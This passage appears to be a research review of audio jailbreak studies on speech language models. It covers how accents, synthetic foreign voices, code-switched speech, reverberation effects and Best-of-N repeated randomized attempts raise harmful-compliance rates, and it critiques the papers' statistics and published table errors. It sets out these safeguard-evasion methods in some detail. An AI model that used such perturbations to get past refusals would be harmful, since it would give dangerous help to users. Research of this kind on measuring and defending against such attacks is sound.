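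Changing the voice without changing the accent had effects of similar size. The American baseline uses a default voice that the researchers describe as gender-neutral. With male and female American voices, the average rose to 23.5% and 23.4%, close to the Australian figure. Qwen2-Audio's rate doubled to 15.4% with either voice, a larger increase than any of the three accents caused. A gap of a few percentage points between two accents may therefore reflect only the choice of voice.

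Peng and colleagues also had six PhD students record some of the requests. The average success rate for these human voices was 21.5%, close to the synthetic baseline, so the synthetic speech does not seem to have distorted the overall rate. Their results do not separate the six speakers by accent.

The baseline is slightly uncertain because the paper gives two rates for GLM-4-Voice on the same American clips, 26.4% and 19.5%. With the lower rate, the American average falls to 21.5%, and the gap to the Indian voice grows from 2.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

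### Foreign-language voices reading English

In the tests by Roh and colleagues, foreign-language voices had an average jailbreak success rate of 11.42%, more than five times the rate for American English. The seven published rates average 12.8%, but the dataset description lists eight voice settings, and an eighth rate of about 1.7% would bring the average down to 11.42%. With either average, the increase is too large to be chance. It appears in all five models for every language except Chinese, where MERaLiON's rate was below its American English rate.

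The cause of the increase is less clear. Text-to-speech software learns from its training data which sounds go with which letters. A Japanese person speaking English has usually learned how English words sound, but software trained only on Japanese has not, and may distort words in ways that no human speaker would. Roh and colleagues at one point describe these voices as native speakers reading English, although the voices are synthetic. They also suggest that synthesis artefacts may explain why the voices are so effective.

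The Chinese results are hard to reconcile with a general effect of foreign accents. Chinese voices reading English had a jailbreak success rate of 2.78%, below the Singaporean regional voice and about a seventh of the Japanese rate. The Chinese voices may have been trained on some English recordings as well as Chinese ones, which would make their English clearer, but the paper does not describe their training.

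The two studies also differ on Indian English. The Tamil voices reading English had about three times the American rate, while Peng and colleagues' Indian English voice raised the average by only about a tenth. The models and judges differ, so the ratios are not directly comparable, but a Tamil voice reading English is a poor substitute for an Indian speaker of English.

The same five models complied with 5.4% of requests in Spanish and 6.3% in Portuguese, but with 14.1% and 15.7% when Spanish and Portuguese voices read the requests in English. Safety training is probably stronger in English, so a model that understood both versions equally well should have refused the English one more often. The opposite result suggests that the mismatch between the words and their pronunciation causes much of the increase in compliance. It doesn't establish whether a human accent would have the same effect.

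Mispronunciation could raise the success rate by disguising the word that would have triggered a refusal while leaving enough of the request for the model to answer. It could also produce harmless replies that the judge, Llama Guard 3, wrongly labels unsafe. Llama Guard 3 wrongly labelled a reply in one of the paper's own examples of a successful jailbreak, from an Italian clip with added reverberation. The request was for a fake news story that could cause panic, but the model wrote a harmless item about an update to a card game.

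Roh and colleagues did not publish word error rates for the foreign-language voices or a benign control for any accent. Without them, the 11.42% is best read as a result about badly matched synthetic voices, which an attacker could still use. It is weak evidence of how models reply to Japanese or Arabic speakers who talk to them in English.

The two groups of accents differ in how developers trained the voices. The later survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* instead summarises the finding as synthetic non-native accents having higher success rates than native ones. "Native" is imprecise because the comparison group contains regional varieties of English, including Kenyan and Philippine English, which many people speak as a second language.

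### Imitations of celebrities

*Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) converted synthetic speech to sound like Kanye West, Donald Trump and Lucy Liu. All three speak American English, so this condition mostly changes the apparent speaker rather than the accent. Peng and colleagues, who reused the study's editing tools, describe the accent setting as African American, Caucasian and Asian, which are labels for race or ethnicity.

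The collection has 4,700 harmful questions, 2,497 openly harmful and 2,203 more indirect. The table shows, in percentage points, how the imitations changed the jailbreak success rate on the openly harmful questions. GPT-4o-Audio received only 262 of these because of the cost.

| Model | Unedited speech | West | Trump | Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | +17.4 | +20.1 | +12.4 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | +12.8 | +3.3 | −5.9 |
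| MiniCPM-o | 18.2% | +7.9 | +6.4 | +0.8 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | +2.0 | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | +0.3 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | +0.4 | 0 | +1.5 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | −4.8 | −4.2 | −3.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −5.3 | −4.0 | −4.4 |
| BLSP | 47.5% | −7.8 | −8.7 | −9.5 |

The larger SALMONN model became much more compliant with all three imitated accents, and the smaller one with two of them. Three other models became less compliant with every imitated accent. GPT-4o-Audio's results changed by at most four questions. On the indirect questions, the larger SALMONN model's compliance rate rose by only three to four percentage points.

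SALMONN's reaction has little to do with accent in particular. Making part of the recording louder raised the larger model's jailbreak success rate by 16 to 21 points, and background noise raised it by 22 to 29. To look for an explanation, Cheng and colleagues plotted the smaller SALMONN model's internal representations of the clips. The clips still grouped by type of edit in the last layer. In Qwen2-Audio, the clips had begun to group by content by the eighth layer, and the edited clips later converged on the unedited ones. SALMONN therefore seems to carry irrelevant properties of the sound deep into the language model, but these plots cannot show that those properties cause the harmful replies.

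In tests by Peng and colleagues, accents had the opposite effect on the larger SALMONN model. Its jailbreak success rate fell with all three regional voices, and halved with the British one. The model also refuses most harmless requests in other tests, so its safeguards may respond erratically to any unfamiliar sound.

The scoring rule could add to the swings. Cheng and colleagues count a reply as a jailbreak only if Llama Guard 3 labels it unsafe and it is longer than 50 words. Peng and colleagues note that SALMONN often replies with only an agreement to help. An edit that lengthens its replies could therefore raise the measured rate without making the model any more likely to comply.

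### Native and non-native speakers

The comparison with real voices uses the English recordings in RedVox, made by five native and 13 proficient non-native speakers. Savoldi and colleagues included all 18 speakers, even those who did not agree to release their recordings, but considered only requests in which the harmful content was spoken.

They ranked the replies from best to worst as safe, safe by accident, controversial and unsafe. They then used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, to check whether non-native speakers got worse replies. The size of the difference is a rank-biserial correlation, which in this setting works out as

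r = P(the non-native speaker's reply is worse) − P(the native speaker's reply is worse)

for two replies picked at random, one from each group. Ties count for neither side. A value of 0 means no overall difference, and 1 means that every non-native speaker's reply is worse than every native speaker's.

Six of the eight models gave non-native speakers significantly worse replies. The effect was negligible by the researchers' standard (r below 0.1) in three of the six, small in Gemma 4 and Voxtral, and medium in GPT-realtime-2 (r = 0.346).

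The effect in GPT-realtime-2 comes largely from misunderstanding. Savoldi and colleagues report that the model gave non-native speakers more replies that were harmless but unrelated to the request. Because their scale ranks such a reply below a refusal, r can be high even when no one receives harmful help. If a model misunderstands 10 of 100 requests from native speakers and 40 of 100 from non-native speakers, and refuses the rest, r is 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.30, although every reply is harmless. The GPT-realtime-2 result is therefore good evidence of unequal comprehension, but much weaker evidence that a non-native accent makes jailbreaks easier.

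Judge errors probably do not explain why this model stands out. A bad Whisper transcript of a non-native speaker could make a relevant reply look unrelated, but all eight models answered the same recordings, so bad transcripts should have affected the others too.

The design limits what the test can show. With only five native speakers, one unusual voice or poor microphone affects about a fifth of the native recordings. The researchers divided 531 English source requests among the 18 speakers, about 30 each, so the two groups read largely different requests. The test treats replies to the same speaker as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. It is also one-sided, so it could not detect a model that treated native speakers worse. The non-native speakers are researchers with good English, so people with stronger accents might get different results.

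Even so, this test comes closest to the situation of ordinary speakers, and it does not support the large increases found with foreign-language voices. Both studies tested Qwen2-Audio. Its jailbreak success rate rose from 1.9% to 33.2% with Japanese voices reading English, but with human speakers, the difference between native and non-native English was negligible or not statistically significant.

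### Accent in harmless conversations

Some models treat speakers differently by accent when the request is harmless. *VIBE* (2026) measured how open-ended replies to real recorded speech vary with the speaker's accent, then repeated the test on a second collection with 24 speakers, different first languages and more varied sentences. Models with more accent bias in the first test generally had more in the second (rank correlation 0.76). Average bias scores were highest when models gave advice (8.25) and lowest when they reviewed candidates (1.97).

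*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports more mixed results. One model, LFM2-Audio, gave its most helpful replies to a Southern British accent and its least helpful to an Eastern European one, a gap of 0.59 points in an automatic judge's scores. In Qwen3-Omni, the largest gap between accents was 0.14 points. The models were about equally polite to everyone, with 88% of respectfulness comparisons ending in a tie. When the judge instead picked the best and worst replies from groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

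These studies show that accent can affect a model's reply, but neither measures whether models refuse harmful requests. A model might give worse advice to someone with an Eastern European accent and still refuse the same harmful requests from everyone.

Regional accents may hardly affect comprehension. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), a Voxtral model answered between 78.75% and 80.50% of multiple-choice questions correctly across six American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its accuracy by up to 5.25 percentage points, three times the gap between the best and worst voices.

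## Speech that mixes two languages

A German speaker who also knows English might ask a voice assistant, "Kannst du mir a recipe for pancakes geben?" This is code-switching, which some researchers call code-mixing. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of work on mixed text and speech, cites evidence that speech recognisers' word error rates rise by a relative 30% to 50% when speakers mix languages.

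The language that supplies the grammar of a mixed sentence is its matrix language, and the other is the embedded language. German is the matrix language of the pancake question because the verb "geben" (give) comes at the end, as German grammar requires. In "Can you give me ein Rezept for Pfannkuchen?" the word order is English, so English is the matrix language. The linguist Carol Myers-Scotton developed this account, and researchers now use it to generate artificial mixed sentences that resemble natural speech.

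Only Ceccatelli and colleagues appear to have measured how mixed speech affects refusal. Their experiment follows several years of similar tests on text.

### Mixed-language text

In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) took 315 harmful requests that already existed in ten languages and had GPT-4o merge the ten versions of each request into one prompt. The average prompt contained about eight languages, far more than a person would use in a sentence. GPT-4o also judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it was relevant to the request. The table shows averages over the six models in the main comparison.

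| Prompt language | Jailbreak success rate | Relevant replies |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2% | 92.8% |
| Chinese | 17.0% | 92.6% |
| Korean | 21.6% | 87.0% |
| Javanese | 26.0% | 63.2% |
| Mixed | 30.4% | 74.4% |

The abstract reports that mixing languages raises the success rate by 46.7% over English, but in these averages the rate more than doubles. The 46.7% figure may be an error, since 46.74% is also the success rate of one model, Qwen 1.5, on the mixed prompts.

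Much of the increase could come from the rarer languages in the mixture, because Javanese alone reached 26.0%. Claude 3 Sonnet complied with 8.9% of requests in Javanese and 3.2% of the mixed ones. But when Yoo and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3, prompts in two languages succeeded more often than prompts in one, and the rate rose as they added languages. The average for mixed prompts fell from 30.4% to 26.2% when language models wrote the translations instead of people. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the human translators used more slang, which made harmful requests harder to recognise.

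Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, tested text closer to ordinary bilingual writing. They inserted English into sentences in ten matrix languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Spanish, and kept about 60% of each sentence in the matrix language. On a set of widely recognised harms, the average attack success rate rose from 9% to 68% for a small Phi model, from 18% to 72% for Mistral 7B, and from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B.

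The increases for Phi and Mistral are much larger than any that Yoo and colleagues found, but the baseline for all three models is English. The Bengali–English prompts mix two languages and are also mostly Bengali, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. The baseline and mixed-language rates also may not come from matching sets of prompts, because every baseline rate corresponds to a whole number of replies out of 74 and most of the mixed-language rates do not.

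Banerjee and colleagues also estimated how much each word influenced the reply. In one Hindi–English example, the score for the word meaning "destruction" was 0.92 in English and 0.33 in the mixed version, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model gave a harmful answer only to the mixed version. Harmful words may therefore influence the reply less in mixed sentences, although this example cannot show that the lower score caused the harmful answer.

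A more controlled experiment suggests that refusal rates depend on which words are in which language. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, divided 190 harmful requests into an instruction, such as "write a guide", and the harmful content. They translated either part, or both, into Chinese or Spanish and left the rest in English. The table shows how many percentage points lower the refusal rate was when they translated the harmful content than when they translated the instruction.

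| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.5 | 1.6 |

GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of requests in every combination. Only the Spanish result for Mistral remains significant after correcting for multiple tests, with a 95% interval from 8.4 to 18.9 points. The harmful content is also usually longer than the instruction, so translating it puts more of the sentence into another language. The experiment still shows that a model can refuse two prompts at different rates even when both mix the same two languages.

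Safety filters can also fail on mixed text. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes Indian languages with English, most models scored below 50% at detecting harmful content. *Going PLACES* (2026) used prompts that people had written for image generators. The filter ShieldGemma labeled more than 90% of them safe in each form, but it labeled 2.13% unsafe in English and safe in the original mixture. That 2.13% was more than a fifth of all the prompts it flagged in English.

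### How SpeechJBB mixes languages

Ceccatelli and colleagues released SpeechJBB in June 2026. To make its mixed-language requests, they gave GPT-4o the same request in two languages and told it to combine the two versions, using only words from them and taking roughly half from each.

Four of the ten language pairs mix English with another language. The other language is always the matrix language, which supplies the grammar, so the set has no English sentences with a few foreign words added. The remaining six pairs mix two non-English languages, such as German with Italian, and the first language in the pair's name supplies the grammar.

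The single synthetic voice came from XTTS, a multilingual text-to-speech model. The reviewer who checked the sentences and audio also judged whether the switches came at natural points. The non-English pairs averaged about 3.6 on UTMOS, an automatic measure of naturalness, compared with 3.5 for single-language clips in the same four languages, so the mixed clips did not sound noticeably more artificial by that measure. Ceccatelli and colleagues report word error rates only for the single-language clips, so the figures don't show whether speech recognisers make more errors on the mixed ones.

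They also tested the models with harmless requests, with invented words inserted into the speech, and with a defensive prompt.

### Results for nine models

The table shows jailbreak success rates, with 95% intervals for the two kinds of mixed speech. Each model received 500 requests in a single language, 400 that mixed English with another language, and 600 that mixed two non-English languages.

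| Model | Single languages | English-mixed pairs | Non-English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7% | 2.6% (1.4 to 4.6) | 7.9% (6.0 to 10.4) |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6% | 3.8% (2.3 to 6.1) | 14.2% (11.6 to 17.2) |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2% | 7.3% (5.1 to 10.2) | 12.3% (9.9 to 15.2) |
| GPT-4o | 6.8% | 7.8% (5.5 to 10.8) | 16.8% (14.0 to 20.0) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.8% | 10.8% (8.1 to 14.2) | 15.7% (13.0 to 18.8) |
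| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6% | 24.0% (20.1 to 28.4) | 27.8% (24.4 to 31.5) |
| Gemma 4 | 24.2% | 29.8% (25.5 to 34.4) | 33.0% (29.4 to 36.9) |
| SALMONN | 24.8% | 19.5% (15.9 to 23.7) | 10.7% (8.4 to 13.4) |
| Voxtral | 46.8% | 47.8% (42.9 to 52.6) | 49.8% (45.8 to 53.8) |
| Mean | 16.39% | 17.01% (15.8 to 18.3) | 20.92% (19.9 to 22.0) |

Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to speech that mixes two non-English languages, followed by speech that mixes English with another language, and then speech in a single language. They say this order holds across models, but only six of the nine follow it fully. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3n complied slightly less often with English-mixed speech than with single languages, and SALMONN showed the reverse order.

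The average increase for English-mixed pairs, 0.62 percentage points, is well within sampling error. The 95% interval for the difference is about −1.0 to 2.3 points if every reply is treated as independent. Gemma 4 had the largest increase, 5.6 points, but its intervals for single-language and English-mixed speech still overlap.

Non-English pairs had a clearer effect. In six models, they raised the success rate enough that its interval does not overlap with the interval for single languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest average rate in the study across all clips, 4.8%, but its rate almost triples with non-English pairs. Voxtral has the highest average, 48.3%, and its rate hardly changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro would still be far less likely to give harmful help to a user who switches between German and Italian than Voxtral would be to a user who speaks one language.

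SALMONN is the exception, as its success rate fell by more than half. Its refusal rate rose from 72.0% for single languages to 84.3% for non-English pairs, but it also refused 69% of harmless requests in those pairs, so the lower success rate is poor evidence of better safeguards.

Ceccatelli and colleagues applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the refusal rates to test whether the pattern holds across models. The test ranks the nine changes by size, ignoring direction, and sums the ranks of those in the less common direction. Refusal fell in every model except SALMONN, whose increase was the second smallest of the nine changes, so W = 2 and p = 0.012.

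The same test on jailbreak success rates gives a weaker result. SALMONN is again the only exception, but its change is now the largest, so W = 9 and p is about 0.13. A simpler test that uses only the direction of each change gives p of about 0.04. The evidence that non-English pairs reduce refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increase harmful help, which depends on how much weight SALMONN gets.

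Refusals fell more than successful jailbreaks rose because many of the lost refusals became deflections. The mean refusal rate fell by 11.8 points, from 81.5% for single languages to 69.8% for non-English pairs. Deflections rose by 7.3 points and successful jailbreaks by 4.5. In Voxtral, refusals fell by 13.7 points, but successful jailbreaks rose by only 3.0. The judge and the human raters disagreed most often about whether a response was a deflection or a jailbreak, particularly for non-English pairs, so the rise of 4.5 points is less certain than its sampling interval suggests.

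### Mixing two languages or leaving out English

The single-language average (16.39%) includes English, which typically had the lowest success rate, while the figure for non-English pairs (20.92%) excludes it. Part of the difference therefore comes from leaving out English and would appear even if mixing languages had no effect. The abstract lists both single non-English languages and non-English pairs as the inputs with the highest success rates.

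A fairer baseline is the average for German, Spanish, French and Italian on their own. The published tables combine these with English, but the combined rate limits what the baseline can be. If m is the average over all five languages and e is the rate for English, the average for the other four is

x = (5m − e) / 4

With m at 16.39%, x would be 20.5% if no English request succeeded, and 16.4% if English were no safer than the average. The true value should lie between these two, so mixing two non-English languages would add between 0.4 and 4.5 percentage points. The headline comparison gives the higher figure.

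Repeating the calculation for each model gives firmer evidence that the absence of English does not explain the whole increase. Six models had higher success rates with non-English pairs than the maximum possible value of x, which assumes that they refused every English request. The excess ranges from 2.8 points in Gemma 4 to 8.4 points in Gemma 3n. Voxtral and Audio Flamingo 3 do not exceed their maximums, so the absence of English could explain their whole increase. Without SALMONN, the average effect of non-English pairs is between 3.0 and 6.9 points.

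The interpretation of the English-mixed result also depends on the baseline. These clips are German, Spanish, French or Italian sentences with English words in them, so the natural comparison is with the same four languages unmixed. The clips' average jailbreak success rate of 17.01% is at most 0.6 percentage points above that baseline and could be 3.5 points below it. Adding English words to a sentence in another language may therefore make a model slightly safer, as Ceccatelli and colleagues suggest by calling the presence of English stabilising.

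### Accent and matrix language

Another difficulty is that the accent changes along with the language mixture. XTTS needs a language setting, and Ceccatelli and colleagues always set it to the matrix language, so the Italian words in a German–Italian request have a German accent. The researchers consider this typical of fluent code-switching. It also avoids a common fault of synthetic mixed speech that Mazumder and Anil describe, in which the voice or accent changes at each switch.

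It also means that every mixed clip, but no single-language clip, contains words spoken in a foreign accent. In tests by Roh and colleagues, jailbreak success rates rose several-fold when voices built for other languages read English. Mispronounced words, rather than the switch between languages, could therefore account for some of the increase in SpeechJBB. But if accent were the main cause, the English-mixed clips should have had higher rates too, because a German, Spanish, French or Italian voice setting reads their English words.

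The matrix language, which supplies the grammar and the accent, is also unevenly distributed. It is German in three of the six non-English pairs, Spanish in two, French in one and Italian in none, while each of these languages is the matrix language in one English-mixed pair. Moving from English-mixed to non-English pairs therefore removes English and also doubles the share of sentences with German as the matrix language, from a quarter to a half. German had by far the highest success rate in the single-language tests by Roh and colleagues. If its rate was also high in SpeechJBB, the baseline for non-English pairs should give German extra weight, and the effect of mixing would be smaller than the limits above.

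The published success rates cover only speech with one matrix language (the language that supplies the grammar) per pair, so they describe the combined effect of mixing, accent and sentence structure. To check the effect of sentence structure, researchers could reverse each pair, so that a German sentence with Italian words also exists as an Italian sentence with German words. Reading single-language requests aloud with the wrong language setting would show the effect of accent without mixing, and typing the mixed requests would remove the accent.

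The mixture is also only partly controlled, because GPT-4o had to take about half the words from each language but no rule set which ones. The most harmful words may therefore be in the matrix language in some requests and in the embedded language in others. Zhou and colleagues' results with text suggest that this can change how often a model refuses.

### No tests with bilingual speakers

No published jailbreak test appears to use recordings of bilingual people mixing languages, whether Hindi with English, Mandarin with English, Spanish with English, or an African language with English or French. SpeechJBB includes Spanish–English requests, but in a synthetic voice. Savoldi and colleagues used human voices in the same five languages, but each recording contains only one language.

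The gap leaves out many of the people who code-switch most. Banerjee and colleagues name South Asia, Africa and Latin America as regions where code-switching is especially common. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes it as a normal way of communicating in African settings rather than a form of attack. The review also cites a text experiment by Song and colleagues in which mixed-language prompts got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 in 67% of cases and GPT-4 in 40%. Those models are old, and the results for GPT-5.4-mini show that at least one newer model refuses mixed-language text very reliably.

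Recordings of natural code-switching exist, mostly for pairs that include English, and researchers have used them to test transcription and comprehension. *Direct Preference Optimization for English-Mandarin Code-Switching Speech Recognition in Audio LLMs* (2026) uses SEAME, a collection of Mandarin–English speech from Southeast Asia. It identifies three common errors in audio language models: they leave out one of the languages, translate the whole sentence into one language instead of transcribing it, or produce repeated or invented text. MERaLiON makes such errors even though its developers trained it on a large amount of code-switched speech.

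Each error could affect refusal differently. A model that drops the language containing the harmful words may answer a harmless question instead, while one that translates the whole request into English may recognise the harm more easily.

*CS3-Bench* (2025) tests spoken conversation in Mandarin with some English, and every model it covers performed significantly worse than on a single language. According to the paper, English appears in everyday Mandarin mainly as set expressions, names and specialised terms. This is much lighter mixing than in SpeechJBB, where about half the words come from each language. A single English term in a Mandarin request could be the harmful word or unrelated to the harm, so success rates from evenly mixed sentences may not apply to speech with only occasional English.

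## Accent and language combined with room sound and repeated attempts

The language and accent comparisons above mostly used clean recordings and one attempt per request. In real use, speech picks up room sound before it reaches a phone or smart speaker, and anyone who gets a refusal can ask again in another voice or language. Jailbreak success rates rise sharply with both room sound and repeated attempts, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from accent or language.

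### Reverberation, echo and whisper effects

In a room with hard walls, speech reaches the microphone directly and then as many overlapping reflections that blur each syllable into the next, an effect called reverberation. Roh and colleagues simulated three kinds of reverberation by combining clean clips with recordings of how a space or object responds to sound. One imitates an ordinary room, one a railway setting, and one the resonance of a Teisco guitar.

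The echo effect repeats the speech once, more quietly, a moment later. The whisper effect lowers the volume, muffles the high frequencies and adds a faint hiss. It keeps the sound of the vocal cords vibrating, so the result sounds more like a quiet, muffled voice than a real whisper.

The guitar setting gave the paper's largest average increase in success rate across the six languages, 27.41 percentage points, from 6.23% to 33.64%. The increase was 15.60 points in English and 33.98 in Italian.

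### Errors in the published tables

Some of the paper's results for altered sound cannot be right. In the main language table, most figures in the "average" column are increases, not success rates. For French with room reverberation, the column gives 27.02%, but the five models' success rates average 31.8%.

A more serious problem is that the whisper rows for Spanish, German, Italian and Portuguese repeat figures from the reverberation rows. Four of the five Spanish rates, for example, are identical to those for railway reverberation. The paper highlights a 42-point increase for whispered German on Ultravox, but the rate behind it, 47.79%, is also the model's German rate with the guitar setting. Only the English and French whisper rows look usable. The whisper effect barely changed the average rate in English (2.0% to 2.2%) and raised it from 4.8% to 8.2% in French.

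Other rows also contain repeated figures, though fewer. With the guitar setting, the English row has only three different rates for five models, and DiVA has exactly 34.71% in Spanish, German and Italian. Each rate comes from about 1,040 clips, so this many exact matches are unlikely to be chance. Roh and colleagues' slides for their COLM 2025 conference presentation repeat the headline figures without correcting these rows. Differences of a few percentage points are therefore unreliable, though the larger patterns don't depend on any single figure.

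### How much accent and language add

The table shows average success rates recalculated from the individual results for each model. It leaves out the whisper effect.

| Sound | American English | Regional accent voices | Foreign-language voices | Five other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.0% | 2.5% | 12.8% | 7.1% |
| Echo | 2.5% | 10.1% | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| Room | 27.7% | 32.2% | 26.8% | 29.9% |
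| Railway | 28.4% | 28.8% | 26.9% | 28.4% |
| Guitar | 17.6% | 35.0% | 36.3% | 36.8% |

With room or railway reverberation, accent and language make little difference. Jailbreak success rates for all four groups are between about 27% and 32%, and American English loses nearly all of its advantage. Its rate rises by 26.4 points in the railway setting, more than for any other language. In the room setting, the rate for regional accents is 4.5 points higher than for American English, mostly because of MERaLiON and Qwen2-Audio. MiniCPM-o and Ultravox comply slightly less often with regional voices than with American English.

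Accent and language affect success rates much more with echo or the guitar setting. Echo barely changed the rate for American English but quadrupled it for regional voices and tripled it for the other languages. Some echo rows also contain repeated figures, but the result holds when they are excluded. No model's English rate rose by more than 0.8 points, while every unrepeated rate in German, Italian and Portuguese rose by at least 2.9 points. With the guitar setting, accented and non-English speech had about twice the success rate of American English.

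One possible explanation is that echo and the guitar setting distort speech less, since Whisper also made fewer transcription errors on those clips. Models may still recognise a harmful request in mildly distorted American English but miss it in a less familiar voice or language. Heavier reverberation may make them miss it in every voice. Roh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The results for foreign-language voices partly fit it. On clean audio, these voices succeeded about five times as often as regional voices, but in the room setting they succeeded less often. Ultravox's average success rate for them fell from 13.5% on clean audio to 11.8% with room reverberation and 8.6% in the railway setting. Speech that combines a badly matched voice with heavy reverberation may be too unclear for the model to answer the harmful request.

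The paper states that with the guitar setting, regional voices are more vulnerable than foreign-language voices, at 35.39% against 34.74%. The published rows reverse this order, averaging 35.0% for regional voices and 36.3% for foreign-language voices. The paper's lower foreign-language figure may again include the unlisted eighth voice.

### The Kenyan result

The largest single increase in the paper was for the Kenyan voice on MERaLiON, where room reverberation raised the jailbreak success rate by 57.25 points, from 4.00% to 61.25% (245 of 400 requests).

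Most of that increase also occurs without the Kenyan accent. In the same setting, MERaLiON's rate for American English rose by 39.1 points to 44.04%. The Kenyan accent can therefore account for at most about 17 points, which also include any effect of the different voices and the shorter list of requests. The American English rate is slightly doubtful because the same figure appears in the railway row.

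MERaLiON also had similar rates with other accents in the same setting: 58.75% for the South African voice, 59.75% for the Chinese voices reading English and 60.75% for the Arabic ones. The Arabic increase was smaller, at 40.75 points, only because the rate on clean audio was already 20%.

With room reverberation, the Kenyan voice had an average jailbreak success rate of 32.5% across all five models, close to the middle of the six regional accents. It had the lowest rate in the railway setting (24.4%) and the highest in the guitar setting (40.1%). Three of the five guitar figures for Kenya are not possible shares of 400 clips, so the 40.1% average is less certain. If the models were consistently weak against Kenyan English, the rate should not depend so much on the type of reverberation.

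### Whether the replies were harmful

Reverberation can make a model repeat part of a request, describe the recording or produce garbled text. Llama Guard 3, the judge, has no separate label for such replies and may count one as compliance even if it only repeats the harmful words the model heard.

In their conference slides, Roh and colleagues argue that if models could not understand the altered speech, they would reply off topic and the judge would mark those replies safe. This assumes the judge labels off-topic replies correctly, but it mislabeled the card-game update, and humans checked its labels only for echo clips.

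The slides also cite 67.4% accuracy on harmless questions as evidence that the models still understood altered speech. According to the paper, that test used clean questions. The slides attribute the figure to five languages other than English, but it is the average for all six. Without English, the average is 62.8%.

Judge errors probably cannot explain the whole increase. For errors alone to raise the American English success rate from 2% to 28% in the railway setting, the judge would have to mark about 27% of harmless replies as unsafe, but in the echo check it wrongly marked 1.6%. However, a smaller error rate could easily produce the gaps of a few points between accents.

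*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) simulated rooms of several sizes and found that reverberation had minimal impact on two Gemini 1.5 models and DiVA. Roh and colleagues, however, found that DiVA's jailbreak success rate for American English rose from 1.0% to 24.8% with room reverberation and to 32.7% in the railway setting. Both studies used synthetic American voices, so accent cannot explain the conflict, but their requests, simulated spaces and judges differed.

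Hughes and colleagues also tested accents one at a time, using synthetic voices. No accent raised the jailbreak success rate against either Gemini model by more than about five points. DiVA's results varied more, but the researchers still considered the differences minimal.

### The origin of repeated attempts

Single changes had so little effect that Hughes and colleagues began combining them at random and trying again. In their method, Best-of-N jailbreaking, a request counts as a success if the model complies with any of N altered versions. For audio, they used 159 harmful requests read aloud by people and varied the speed, pitch, volume and background sound, but not the accent or language.

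After up to 7,200 attempts per request, success rates were 59% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% for GPT-4o's Realtime API and 87% for DiVA. The rates followed a regular curve as the number of attempts grew:

−log(J) = a × N^(−b)

Here J is the success rate as a fraction, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Hughes and colleagues predicted the final audio success rates from only the first 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

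Some of the success came from repetition alone. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same recording can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. To measure this effect, Hughes and colleagues also replayed unaltered recordings 500 times. With the same number of attempts, altered recordings succeeded three times as often as unaltered ones on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

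Successful recordings drew a harmful reply only 15% of the time on average when the researchers played them again. Adding "please" at the start and "thanks" at the end reduced that to about 2%. None of the 480 combinations of changes worked on more than 4% of requests. The method did not find a sound that reliably disables safeguards. It seems to succeed by trying many slightly different recordings until one draws a harmful reply.

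### Repeated attempts across languages and accents

Feng and colleagues applied this method to language and accent. They gave ten open models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each in 20 spoken versions. The first was in plain English, spoken in the synthetic voice of a middle-aged man with a neutral accent. For the other 19, they randomly varied six features at once: language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate. They used ten languages and three accent settings (neutral, mild non-native and strong non-native).

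The models complied with 7.1% of the plain requests on average. When a request counted as a success if the model complied with any of its 20 versions, the average rose to 45.8%.

That increase does not by itself show that accent or language weakens safeguards. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

J = 1 − (1 − p)^N

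If each attempt has a 7.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 44.5% over eight attempts, close to the published 45.8%, and 77.1% over 20. The versions could therefore produce the published rate or a higher one even if they were no more effective than the plain request.

Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Feng and colleagues also set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, so replaying a clip should normally give the same reply. The formula estimates what 20 attempts could achieve if each change of voice or language counted as an independent attempt but didn't raise the average rate of harmful replies.

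A second test by Feng and colleagues is a better comparison. They kept the English recording and made 20 versions of it by changing its sound, such as its speed, pitch or background noise. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to each model's own rate on plain requests.

| Model | One plain attempt | 20 versions, sound only | 20 versions, language and voice | 20 independent attempts, calculated |
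|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 62% | 55% | 99% |
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 40% | 66% | 99% |
| MiDashengLM | 13% | 37% | 60% | 94% |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7% | 34% | 59% | 77% |
| Voxtral Mini | 6% | 24% | 53% | 71% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2% | 13% | 53% | 33% |
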